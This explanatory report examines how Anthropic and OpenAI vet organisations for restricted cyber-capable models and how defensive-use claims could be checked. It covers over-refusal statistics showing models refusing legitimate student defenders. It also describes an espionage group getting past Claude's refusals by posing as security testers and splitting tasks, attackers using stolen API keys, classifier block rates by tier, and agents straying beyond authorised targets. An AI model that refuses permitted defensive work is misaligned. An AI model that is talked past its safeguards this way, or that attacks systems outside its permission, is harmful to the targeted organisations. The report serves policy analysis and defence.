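# Checking whether organisations given restricted AI models use them only for defence

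## What a defensive-use claim is and what checking it would involve

During 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI began to offer some of their models only to customers they had approved. These restricted models, some of which are versions of public models but with fewer safeguards, can find security flaws in software and write code to exploit them. To get access, a customer states that it will use the model only to protect systems it owns or has permission to test. This statement is a defensive-use claim. Checking it requires finding out what the customer did with the model after getting access, and the provider usually sees only part of that.

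The weakest form of a defensive-use claim is a statement of purpose typed into a prompt. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the coding tool Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged the group to be Chinese and state-sponsored. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the operators got round this by saying they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. They also split the campaign into tasks that each looked harmless alone.

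Nothing in the group's cover story showed that it was false, because an honest security tester would have typed much the same words. Anthropic noticed the group in mid-September 2025 because its activity went on for so long, and by then the operators had already taken data from some of their targets.

Models do not handle such statements consistently either. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives two requests for identical actions in a cloud account that differ only in their preamble. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. In another study, truthful statements of authorisation made refusals more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts that students wrote while defending live systems in an American collegiate competition,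 so every request was legitimate. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed the mention from the same prompts, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that attackers pose as researchers so often that a model may learn to treat such claims as a warning sign. The percentages are out of date, since the models are from 2024, but this explanation probably holds up better.

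In both studies the models reacted to a sentence they had no way to verify. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, say that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) cannot reliably verify a tester's permission. An agent that refuses to touch any live system is useless to professionals, but one that believes every user will eventually help an attacker. An agent could at least examine the target, since a practice server on the user's own machine and a live website call for different answers. But in the researchers' tests, agents examined the site and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs on realistic versions of government, healthcare, power-grid and transport sites, which the researchers think an agent should always refuse to attack.

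### The same code on two servers

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in software that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a programme that gave selected organisations the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning it was unknown to the people who could fix it, until Anthropic reported it to OpenBSD's maintainers. They then issued a patch, a correction to the software.

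Security workers call this kind of private report coordinated disclosure. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between people who find flaws and software makers. It describes a process that starts with discovery of the flaw, followed by a report, a check of the report, a fix, a public notice and finally installation of the fix on the affected machines. Attackers can therefore still exploit a publicly known flaw on machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix.

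Some defenders look for flaws in a system by attacking it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". In red teaming, a closely related practice, testers act as a determined opponent of the whole organisation. Both would be crimes without the owner's permission.

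Suppose a hospital's system administrator asks a model for a proof of concept, a short program that demonstrates a flaw by exploiting it. She runs it on the hospital's own web server, gets in, installs the patch, and runs it again to make sure it now fails. A stranger sends the model an identical request, receives the same program, and uses it to break into the hospital's server. Nobody could tell from reading the program which use was defensive.

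Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Chinese-speaking operators who had Claude search for flaws in network and security appliances and test exploits on copies in their own lab. Research departments at security companies routinely do the same work. Separately, the operators also tried to exploit the same appliances at government organisations around the world.

### Why some models go only to approved customers

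If a provider cannot tell from a request whether its purpose is defensive, refusing everybody would mostly hurt defenders. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) points out that a criminal looking for a way into a network runs the same scan as a security team looking for openings to close, and that the people who ask AI models for such help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders.

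Helping everybody became harder to justify in 2026. Within a few weeks, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days, some of them in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said that it did not plan to make the model generally available, and that it would need better ways to detect and block the most dangerous outputs before offering models of that class widely. OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for defensive work, first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. According to TechInformed, the company did so because permissive access raises extra concerns about misuse and visibility. TechRound quotes OpenAI as saying that risk "isn't defined by the model alone"; it also depends on the user. In an example OpenAI published for GPT-5.5, a user asks for a proof of concept for a known flaw. The default version declines, offers safer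 help such as a check for vulnerable versions, and sends users who need more to the company's verification programme.

Restricting a model probably does little to prevent attacks that a freely available model can already support, because attackers can use that model instead. Oathout and colleagues gave 1,849 misuse prompts to six models. The most permissive, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, gave a harmful and usable answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so for under 16%, and the two best for under 1%. The case for restriction therefore rests on the abilities that only the strongest models have, and holds only as long as other models lack them.

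Approving access customer by customer means judging each organisation instead of each request. Much then depends on whether the organisation's defensive-use claim is true and stays true.

### Three questions and who can answer them

A defensive-use claim covers three things: who is using the model, which systems they are using it against and with whose permission, and what happens to the findings. The table lists the evidence that could exist for each, with its holder in brackets.

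| Question | Before access | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is using the model? | Identity papers, business registration, professional certificates (provider) | Account and login records (provider); which employee was at work (customer) | Internal investigations, staff records (customer) |
| Against which systems, and with whose permission? | Proof of ownership, signed authorisations (customer and system owner) | Prompts, outputs and classifier flags (provider, if it keeps them); network records (customer and system owner) | Test reports (customer and client); complaints from a target (target) |
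| What happens to the findings? | A disclosure policy (customer) | Records of who copied or exported results (customer) | Reports of flaws (software maker); patches and notices (public); audits (customer and auditor) |

Providers know most about a user's identity, and they know it best at the time of application. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires a government photo ID from individuals and a legal name, address and registration number from organisations. Firms that sell penetration tests must provide evidence that is harder to invent, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. This process is called vetting, or "know your customer" in banking. Once work begins, the provider sees an account and has to assume that the right people are using it. Programs usually identify themselves to a model with an API key, a string of characters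 that works for whoever holds it. Anthropic found that one politically motivated hacker had run a campaign for a month using keys stolen from customers, mixing the campaign's traffic with theirs. In the provider's logs, such an attack looks like activity by the key's rightful owner.

Permission is harder to check from outside. Anthropic asks an organisation's own red team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Unless Anthropic also inspects the approvals, this is self-attestation, meaning that it accepts the customer's own statement without checking it. Real approvals do leave written records. PTP (2024), a firm that offers tests to British public bodies, sends its client an authorisation form to sign, and the two agree on the scope and timing and on whether all parties have consented. A checker could compare such a form with a record of what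 the model attacked, but would need to get the form from the testing firm or its client and the record from the model's provider.

The provider's own record has gaps. It can use classifiers, automated systems that label requests or outputs as suspicious and may block them, and have people review what is flagged. Anthropic used these methods to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but how much misuse it missed is unknown. Linder and colleagues warn that an attacker can split a job into requests that each contribute little, so providers also look for patterns across many sessions. All of this depends on data retention, which means keeping prompts and responses for a period, and some customers are exempt. Even a complete transcript may not show who owns a server mentioned in it. OpenAI still blocks customers in its trusted-access programme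 from exploiting third-party systems, but a penetration tester's client is also a third party. By default, Anthropic allows customers to work only on their own code, products and infrastructure, apart from independent research that they report through disclosure or reward schemes. This makes checking easier, because it is easier to establish that a customer owns a server than that a third party has consented to the work.

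A provider knows least about what happens to the findings. When a customer reports a flaw, the software maker has the report, and a patch and a public notice may follow, but a flaw the customer keeps secret produces none of these. The operators who tested exploits in their lab used one workflow to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and kept the working exploits in a private collection. A customer with a record of honest reports may also be using the model dishonestly. One extortionist whom Anthropic investigated claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the extortionist had also broken into.

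Anthropic's practice suggests a partial remedy. For flaws that still awaited a fix, the company published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short string computed from a text that conceals the text but lets anyone confirm later that it has not changed. A customer that did the same could prove that it knew of a flaw by a certain date, but not that it had told no one else. A suspected leak is just as hard to confirm because, as CERT/CC notes, other people can find the same flaw. If an attacker uses a flaw that a customer discovered last month, the customer may have leaked it, or the attacker may have found it independently.

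### Four ways a claim can fail

A defensive-use claim can be sincere when it is made and still turn out to be false. Other claims are lies from the start, as when the espionage group posed as security testers. Vetting mainly guards against such applicants. It would have stopped people who had only a cover story, but it is less effective against people with real credentials and a second purpose. One of the operators with the private collection of exploits had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations.

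In other cases the customer is honest but an intruder, or an employee with a grudge or a side business, misuses its access. Checks on the customer's security then matter more than checks on its intentions. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that took API keys from an AI vendor's evaluation system and then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days to try to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach the model failed. Anthropic also reports that groups try to get at restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. It found no malicious cyber activity on models of the Mythos class between December 2025 and August 2026, though it can only count what it detected.

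An organisation's purpose can also change. A testing firm might pass vetting in spring, then accept a contract in autumn to supply exploits to a foreign government. Its statement was true at the time of vetting, and its requests to the model may look much the same as before. Anthropic requires separate approval before a customer uses its access to serve clients, and may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Both rules help only if the customer declares the new work or its use of the model reveals it.

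Finally, an autonomous agent may go beyond its instructions even when everyone is acting in good faith. A tester might have permission to attack one server, but the agent follows a connection from it to another company's machine. Agents can do a lot between human decisions. In one example from the espionage campaign, Anthropic describes Claude working for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. An honest tester who supervised an agent as lightly might only find out about the second machine afterwards, by comparing the agent's log with the list of systems the client had agreed to.

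## Anthropic: from Project Glasswing to the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic first tried to keep Claude Mythos Preview in defenders' hands by choosing the defenders itself. When it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it named twelve organisations: itself, the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on lessons learned and flaws fixed, but did not promise to report on how the partners had used the model.

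On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing in industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose them for the damage an attack on them could do. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most members' code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the new members include NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic did not publish a list of the new members, for security reasons according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy. Withholding the names is understandable, but it means the victim of an intrusion cannot look up whether a suspect had access to the model.

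Security teams that Anthropic had not picked could apply to a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on the Claude Opus and Sonnet models. A customer published the approval email it received in September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). The approval lifts the default block on basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work, but only for the uses the applicant described. Anthropic still blocked ransomware development, mass theft of data and the servers that attackers use to control machines they have broken into.

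Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced on 21 August that the company was putting the successor to Mythos Preview into a code-scanning product and would expand the verification programme. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing and the verification programme into one programme with three tiers, as described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier without requiring them to be approved again for current models. Anthropic had selected these members because their software mattered, whereas new applicants to that tier must show that they are authorised to attack systems such as power grids. Some members may therefore have wider access than they could have obtained by applying.

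### The three tiers

The table gives the terms that Anthropic had in force at the start of December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection of attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
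| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations whose testers mainly do offensive work | Organisations that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence, besides identity | A description of the security work | Accreditation, or proof of a security programme and of the testers' skill | Authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
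| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable to its users), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The last rule applies only to people who disclose that intent, so the espionage group that posed as security testers would not have broken it.

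Anthropic also tested how much its classifiers still block in each tier. Todd reports the results on CyScenarioBench, an evaluation of multi-stage attacks, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The classifiers stopped the generally available model at the first prompt every time. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

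Anthropic published these results as evidence that the boundaries between tiers hold. They support that claim, but they also mean that a dishonest organisation with Red Team Access could probably run attacks like those in the test without interruption. Anthropic still blocks some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware or damaging physical systems. For the rest, it relies on vetting customers beforehand and monitoring them afterwards. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes the arrangement as one in which specialists accept closer surveillance in exchange for Claude without its filters. Judging by this test, that description fits Red Team Access but not Defense Access.

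### Work for clients, and the US government's role

Approval for a tier does not cover work on other people's systems, so a penetration-testing firm needs a further approval for each service it sells. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, only the firm's staff operate the model and see its raw output, and the client receives finished work that the staff have reviewed.

In October Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves. By December it had begun to accept applications for defensive tools whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, if data retention is on. It still does not accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. This caution makes sense because each such product would give the model to people Anthropic has never vetted. A member that serves customers without approval breaks the terms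 and can lose its access.

To register a managed service, a firm explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It also names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Under the October terms, the work had to be on code and systems the client owned or operated. However, Anthropic does not list the client's written permission among the things a firm should have ready.

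Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access in depth, together with the US government. Anthropic's terms do not specify which agency is involved or whether the government can veto an applicant. Officials may know things about an applicant that are not in any public register, which could help identify people who have real credentials but also a purpose other than defence. But this is still a judgement about the applicant, made before the work starts. The government is also not neutral, since its agencies include the NSA, which uses Mythos and both attacks and defends systems.

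### What Anthropic checks and what it takes on trust

Anthropic asks applicants for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification directory. If no public link exists, it asks for the full dated document. It usually rejects screenshots and LinkedIn profiles as insufficient. The next table sorts the main requirements by how Anthropic can check them and by which of the three questions they help answer.

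| Requirement | How Anthropic can check it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Government photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie | Itself | Who is applying |
| Control of a linked cloud account | Itself, through a command that the applicant runs | Who is applying |
| Number of users and API-key settings in Claude Console, Anthropic's developer platform | Itself, through the software | Who can use the model |
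| Business registration, listing in an infrastructure sector's registry | Public register | Who is applying |
| Testing accreditation, membership of a professional body, credit for discovering a flaw | Public register | Who is applying, and whether it has reported flaws before |
| Redacted test report or statement of work | Itself, by reading a document the applicant chose | The applicant's experience, and perhaps permission for one past job |
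| Background checks, device controls, limits on outbound traffic | Self-attestation | Who can use the model |
| Description of the planned work | Self-attestation | Which systems the applicant says it will work on |
| Authority to test critical systems (Specialized Access) | Itself, in a review with the US government | With whose permission, at least in general |
| Prior authorisation of each test (in-house and government red teams) | Self-attestation | With whose permission |

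Most of these requirements concern the applicant's identity, and Anthropic can check many of them well, but they establish little about its targets. The best evidence of how it handles its findings is a public credit for a flaw it has reported, which doesn't show whether it has kept others to itself.

Two of these requirements concern permission. An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it is authorised to test systems such as power grids, though the terms do not specify what proof Anthropic accepts or whether the authority must cover each test. An in-house or government red team that applies for Red Team Access only has to confirm that "each test is authorized in advance" by someone with authority over the systems. The team confirms this when it applies, before it has planned most of the tests, so Anthropic has little to inspect at that point. The published terms do not require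 the team to submit the authorisations later either. Somebody inside the organisation presumably sees each one, but as far as the terms show, nobody at Anthropic does.

Anthropic does not list this confirmation among the requirements for penetration-testing firms, although their work involves attacking other people's systems. For an established firm, one accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw is enough. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A statement of work might show that a client consented to a test, but the firm chooses which job to show, redacts the document, and may send a reference instead. Anthropic may be relying on the accreditation bodies to ensure that firms get permission,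 but a credit for discovering a flaw involves no such body.

Anthropic could narrow this gap by asking a customer, some months after approval, for the authorisations for a few tests and comparing them with the prompts it has kept. Anthropic may already do this privately, but this is not in the terms.

Anthropic relies less on trust where its software can enforce a rule. In Claude Console, a workspace cannot use the programme until its settings meet the requirements. If an organisation exceeds its tier's limit on users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. In the two higher tiers, organisations may add only members of the team named in their application. The software can count these users but cannot check that they belong to the team, which only the customer knows.

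### What happens after approval

Every member without an exemption has to accept data retention so that Anthropic can look for misuse. The programme also requires, by default, that people can review what the automated systems flag. In the September approval email, Anthropic reserved the right to narrow or revoke the approval if the customer's activity fell outside the uses the customer had described. A customer's description of its work may therefore be more useful after approval than before, because Anthropic cannot confirm it when it arrives but can later compare it with what the customer asks the model to do. If a company said it would analyse malware and then spends a week probing a foreign telephone network, the mismatch is visible in the prompts.

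The comparison is possible only if Anthropic has the prompts. An organisation that already has a data retention exemption for Claude Fable or Claude Mythos can use every model in the programme for internal work with zero data retention. Anthropic has not published how many organisations have this exemption. The terms do not exclude Specialized Access from it, so a customer with the fewest blocks could apparently also leave the smallest record. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, was still not generally available in early December.

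Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, does not yet support human review of flags. Anthropic therefore limits the programme on Bedrock to organisations with a data retention exemption. This is consistent with its rules, since the exemption covers the missing human review, but it has the odd result that only the customers who are hardest to monitor can take part on Bedrock.

Anthropic does not appear to have published any figures on audits of members or on how often it has narrowed or withdrawn their access. It banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, but that was before either access scheme began. Without figures on members, outsiders cannot tell whether a programme has had no misuse or has just not found any. Even the number of reviews opened and approvals withdrawn would help, and Anthropic could publish it without naming anyone.

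From 15 December 2026, the Defense Access tier will require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which prevents a fake website from capturing and reusing a login. Anthropic will also stop allowing long-lived API keys in that tier, and will allow no API keys at all in Claude Console, as is already the case for the two higher tiers. It recommends replacing the keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's own login system and receives a short-lived credential.

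A thief who steals a key today can use it for up to seven days, and one hacker has already run a month-long campaign with stolen keys. The change should shorten that seven-day limit considerably. It will also make Anthropic's records of who used the model more reliable, but it won't establish whether a legitimate user had permission to attack a particular server.

### What the results measure

Anthropic's main public evidence that members use the models for defence is the number of flaws those members have found. By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. A Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), gives the October figures. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software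 (software whose code anyone can read and reuse) found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the flaws had been rated critical or high.

The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, fewer than half of whom disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Blanco (2026) says in *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* that 33 partners supplied the numbers. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher. If 33 of roughly 200 members responded, that estimate implies that the others found nearly as many flaws each. That seems generous, because about 150 of them joined only in June and partners who found many flaws may have been more likely to respond.

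Outsiders can examine only a different, narrower set of numbers, which come from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws it reports to open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports what the security company VulnCheck had found in the ledger by 2 November. Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings in total, of which 7,349 were in the ledger. Removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports left 5,276, of which only 217, about 4%, were marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 15 new fixes since September, in which time Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings.

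Some of the findings were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity ones. Anthropic reports a true-positive rate of 94.2%, which is hard to reconcile with his results, though one project may not be typical and the company had begun sending some maintainers unverified reports at their request. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company corrected three of the ledger's totals downwards in November because many reported findings duplicated others.

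VulnCheck's criticism is largely fair for the open-source work, but it is a poor measure of what Glasswing's partners did. *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis by KIberblick, points out that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch. The partners may therefore have fixed far more than 217 flaws. Still, when Anthropic (2026) announced a wider effort called the Cyber Mission on 8 October, it said that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

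The totals are good evidence that partners did a great deal of defensive work, but even perfect figures could not show that they did nothing else. A partner that found 1,000 flaws, reported 990 and passed ten to an intelligence service could give the same survey answer as one that found 990 and reported them all. The public ledger helps even less, because it covers reports by Anthropic, whose use of the model was never the main worry.

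A more useful figure would compare, for each customer, the flaws the model confirmed with the flaws somebody later reported or fixed. Anthropic has some of the data this needs wherever it retains outputs. Large gaps would not prove misuse, since maintainers are slow and many findings are false, but they would suggest where to ask questions. At present, members choose what to pass on. The firewall maker SonicWall says it contributes findings and best practices back to Anthropic. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic asked partners only to share what information they could with one another.

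### Who decides who may defend themselves

Critics of Glasswing often complained that a private company had decided who would get the best defensive tool. HaystackID, a data services company, argued in its newsletter that members had a temporary advantage while defenders outside the programme faced the same threats "without the tool". After the June expansion, Tech Jacks Solutions raised the related problem that Anthropic controlled both access and the coordination of disclosure, with no public answer on who decides what is disclosed, when and to whom.

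In June, Anthropic defended limiting access by saying that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had the safeguards needed for a general release. It also expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, possibly without protections against misuse, and wanted the most consequential software repaired first. It agreed that access had to grow, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need it.

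The October merger partly addressed the complaint about access. A regional hospital, a town's water utility or an individual researcher can now apply for Defense Access and may have an answer within two days. Wider access makes checking harder, though. Anthropic could examine 50 large partners closely, but a two-day review of a small applicant cannot go much beyond identity and the applicant's own statements. The limited review is easier to accept because Anthropic's classifiers still block most multi-stage attacks in that tier, according to the CyScenarioBench results.

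The merger did less to make Anthropic accountable for its decisions. Anthropic writes the criteria, judges the applications and can withdraw access at its own discretion. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the terms mention no outside body they could appeal to. In an earlier version of the terms, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake.

Anthropic may also turn down an honest defender for reasons the defender cannot change. In October, the grounds it gave included the legal environment an organisation operates in and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. A utility in a country whose government has that power might be refused however careful it was. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they were more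 likely to pass on or repurpose the capabilities. The December terms do not mention these grounds, so it is unclear whether they still apply.

At the launch in April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually be best suited to this kind of work. Such a body could also hear appeals and check how members use the models. So far the US government is the only outside party with a stated role in admissions. In 2026 it also issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

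## OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began with an application process instead of a list of partners. In February 2026 it launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work alone for hours or days. Individuals who passed an automated identity check had fewer requests refused. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a separate, invitation-only programme for researchers and teams who needed more permissive models.

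On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI said it would extend Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model that could also analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

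The highest level of access became narrower as the models improved. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure as a limited preview on 7 May, and in June only about 30 partners had an updated version, according to CyberMaterial. In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that days earlier the company had delayed another model, Astra, because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6 Cyber in November. It rates both as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning roughly that they can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

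Under the terms in force at the end of November, individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, and Daybreak Blue alone does not loosen the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra or any later general model. OpenAI is working to change the Daybreak Blue restriction for Astra. For now, it decides centrally who may use its most permissive tools, much as Anthropic does.

### How OpenAI approves people and organisations

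An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key, which makes an approved account hard to steal. OpenAI verifies the key's model from signed data the key provides, and does not accept a passkey stored on a phone.

Organisations follow a different process, described in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. An administrator submits a form, and the identity-verification company Persona emails a contact to confirm that the business is real. OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is suitable, and may ask about its security skills and the defensive work it plans to do. Approval does not loosen any restrictions until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or a particular API project.

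Organisations with Daybreak Red must also make employees sign in through a single company login. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval, and by default its API accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. These controls give OpenAI fairly good evidence of which organisation is using the model, though OpenAI still relies on the customer to give access to the right employees.

OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about how it judges applicants. It lists general factors such as identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Under its terms, Anthropic asks testing firms for an accreditation, a redacted report or proof of past work, but OpenAI's help pages include no such request. In April OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria". It may well have them internally, but applicants cannot read them.

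### What each level still refuses

Guardrails outside the model may block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model. Separately, the model itself may refuse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removes the outside guardrails but leaves the model's own refusals in place. Daybreak Red adds models trained to refuse less. OpenAI compared the access levels on an internal set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits.

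| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | No approval needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Main uses | Secure coding, code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws and fixes | Authorised security tests, controlled vulnerability research |
| Models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | The same, plus GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
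| Advanced requests completed in August | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

With Daybreak Blue, the model still declines nearly all of these requests. The large increase in completed requests comes with Daybreak Red. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Stolen cookies can let an attacker into someone's accounts without a password. GPT-5.6 Sol declined with and without Daybreak Blue, as did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber gave a method. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities it would still block for trusted customers, along with stealth, keeping a hidden foothold in a system, deploying malware and exploiting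 third-party systems. GPT-5.6-Cyber's answer is compatible with that list because a red team may have permission to collect cookies, but this means the block on credential theft does not rule out the technique itself.

It is harder to establish what OpenAI still blocks under Daybreak Red. The August post does not identify the 5% of requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber failed to complete. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it has refined the safeguards in both tiers against work that could compromise industrial controls or safety-critical systems, or cause serious injury. Customers must also accept a Cyber Abuse Policy that forbids dual-use work (work that could serve attackers as well as defenders) without permission.

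### The live target

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which permission matters more than technique. A user already has an exploit for a publicly known flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites. The user asks the model to test the exploit on a live site by running `uname`, a harmless command that prints operating system details. If those details come back, the exploit has worked.

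GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines the request and offers to help check systems that the user's organisation owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber complies by writing a program that builds a list of targets from the domain name, tries the exploits and saves the output from any machine it breaks into. OpenAI shows the model testing this program only on a local practice service, but the user could presumably attack a real website just by running it.

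The prompt contains a placeholder domain name and no statement about who owns it. OpenAI would know the account belonged to a customer it had vetted. It might also have a description of the customer's planned work and a promise to stay within the law. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's plan in April listed legal attestations for higher-trust users, and the company confirmed in August that it uses them. But OpenAI's published terms do not require these attestations to list individual targets.

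OpenAI's post describes no way for the company to confirm, at that moment, that the target belongs to the user. It does not mention looking up the domain's owner, asking for written permission or checking the target against an approved list. Both models received the same target and gave different answers, so the access level decided the outcome.

This design is defensible. A company's red team may test hundreds of its own machines in a week, and would get little use from a model that required proof of authorisation each time. A vetted company also risks losing its reputation and its contract, which should deter it from misuse but does much less to deter a dishonest employee or an intruder who has taken over an approved login.

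OpenAI acknowledged the gap in the same post. It said wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. It expected access to broaden as identity checks, "approved-use scoping" and "misuse monitoring" improved, but did not define the last two terms.

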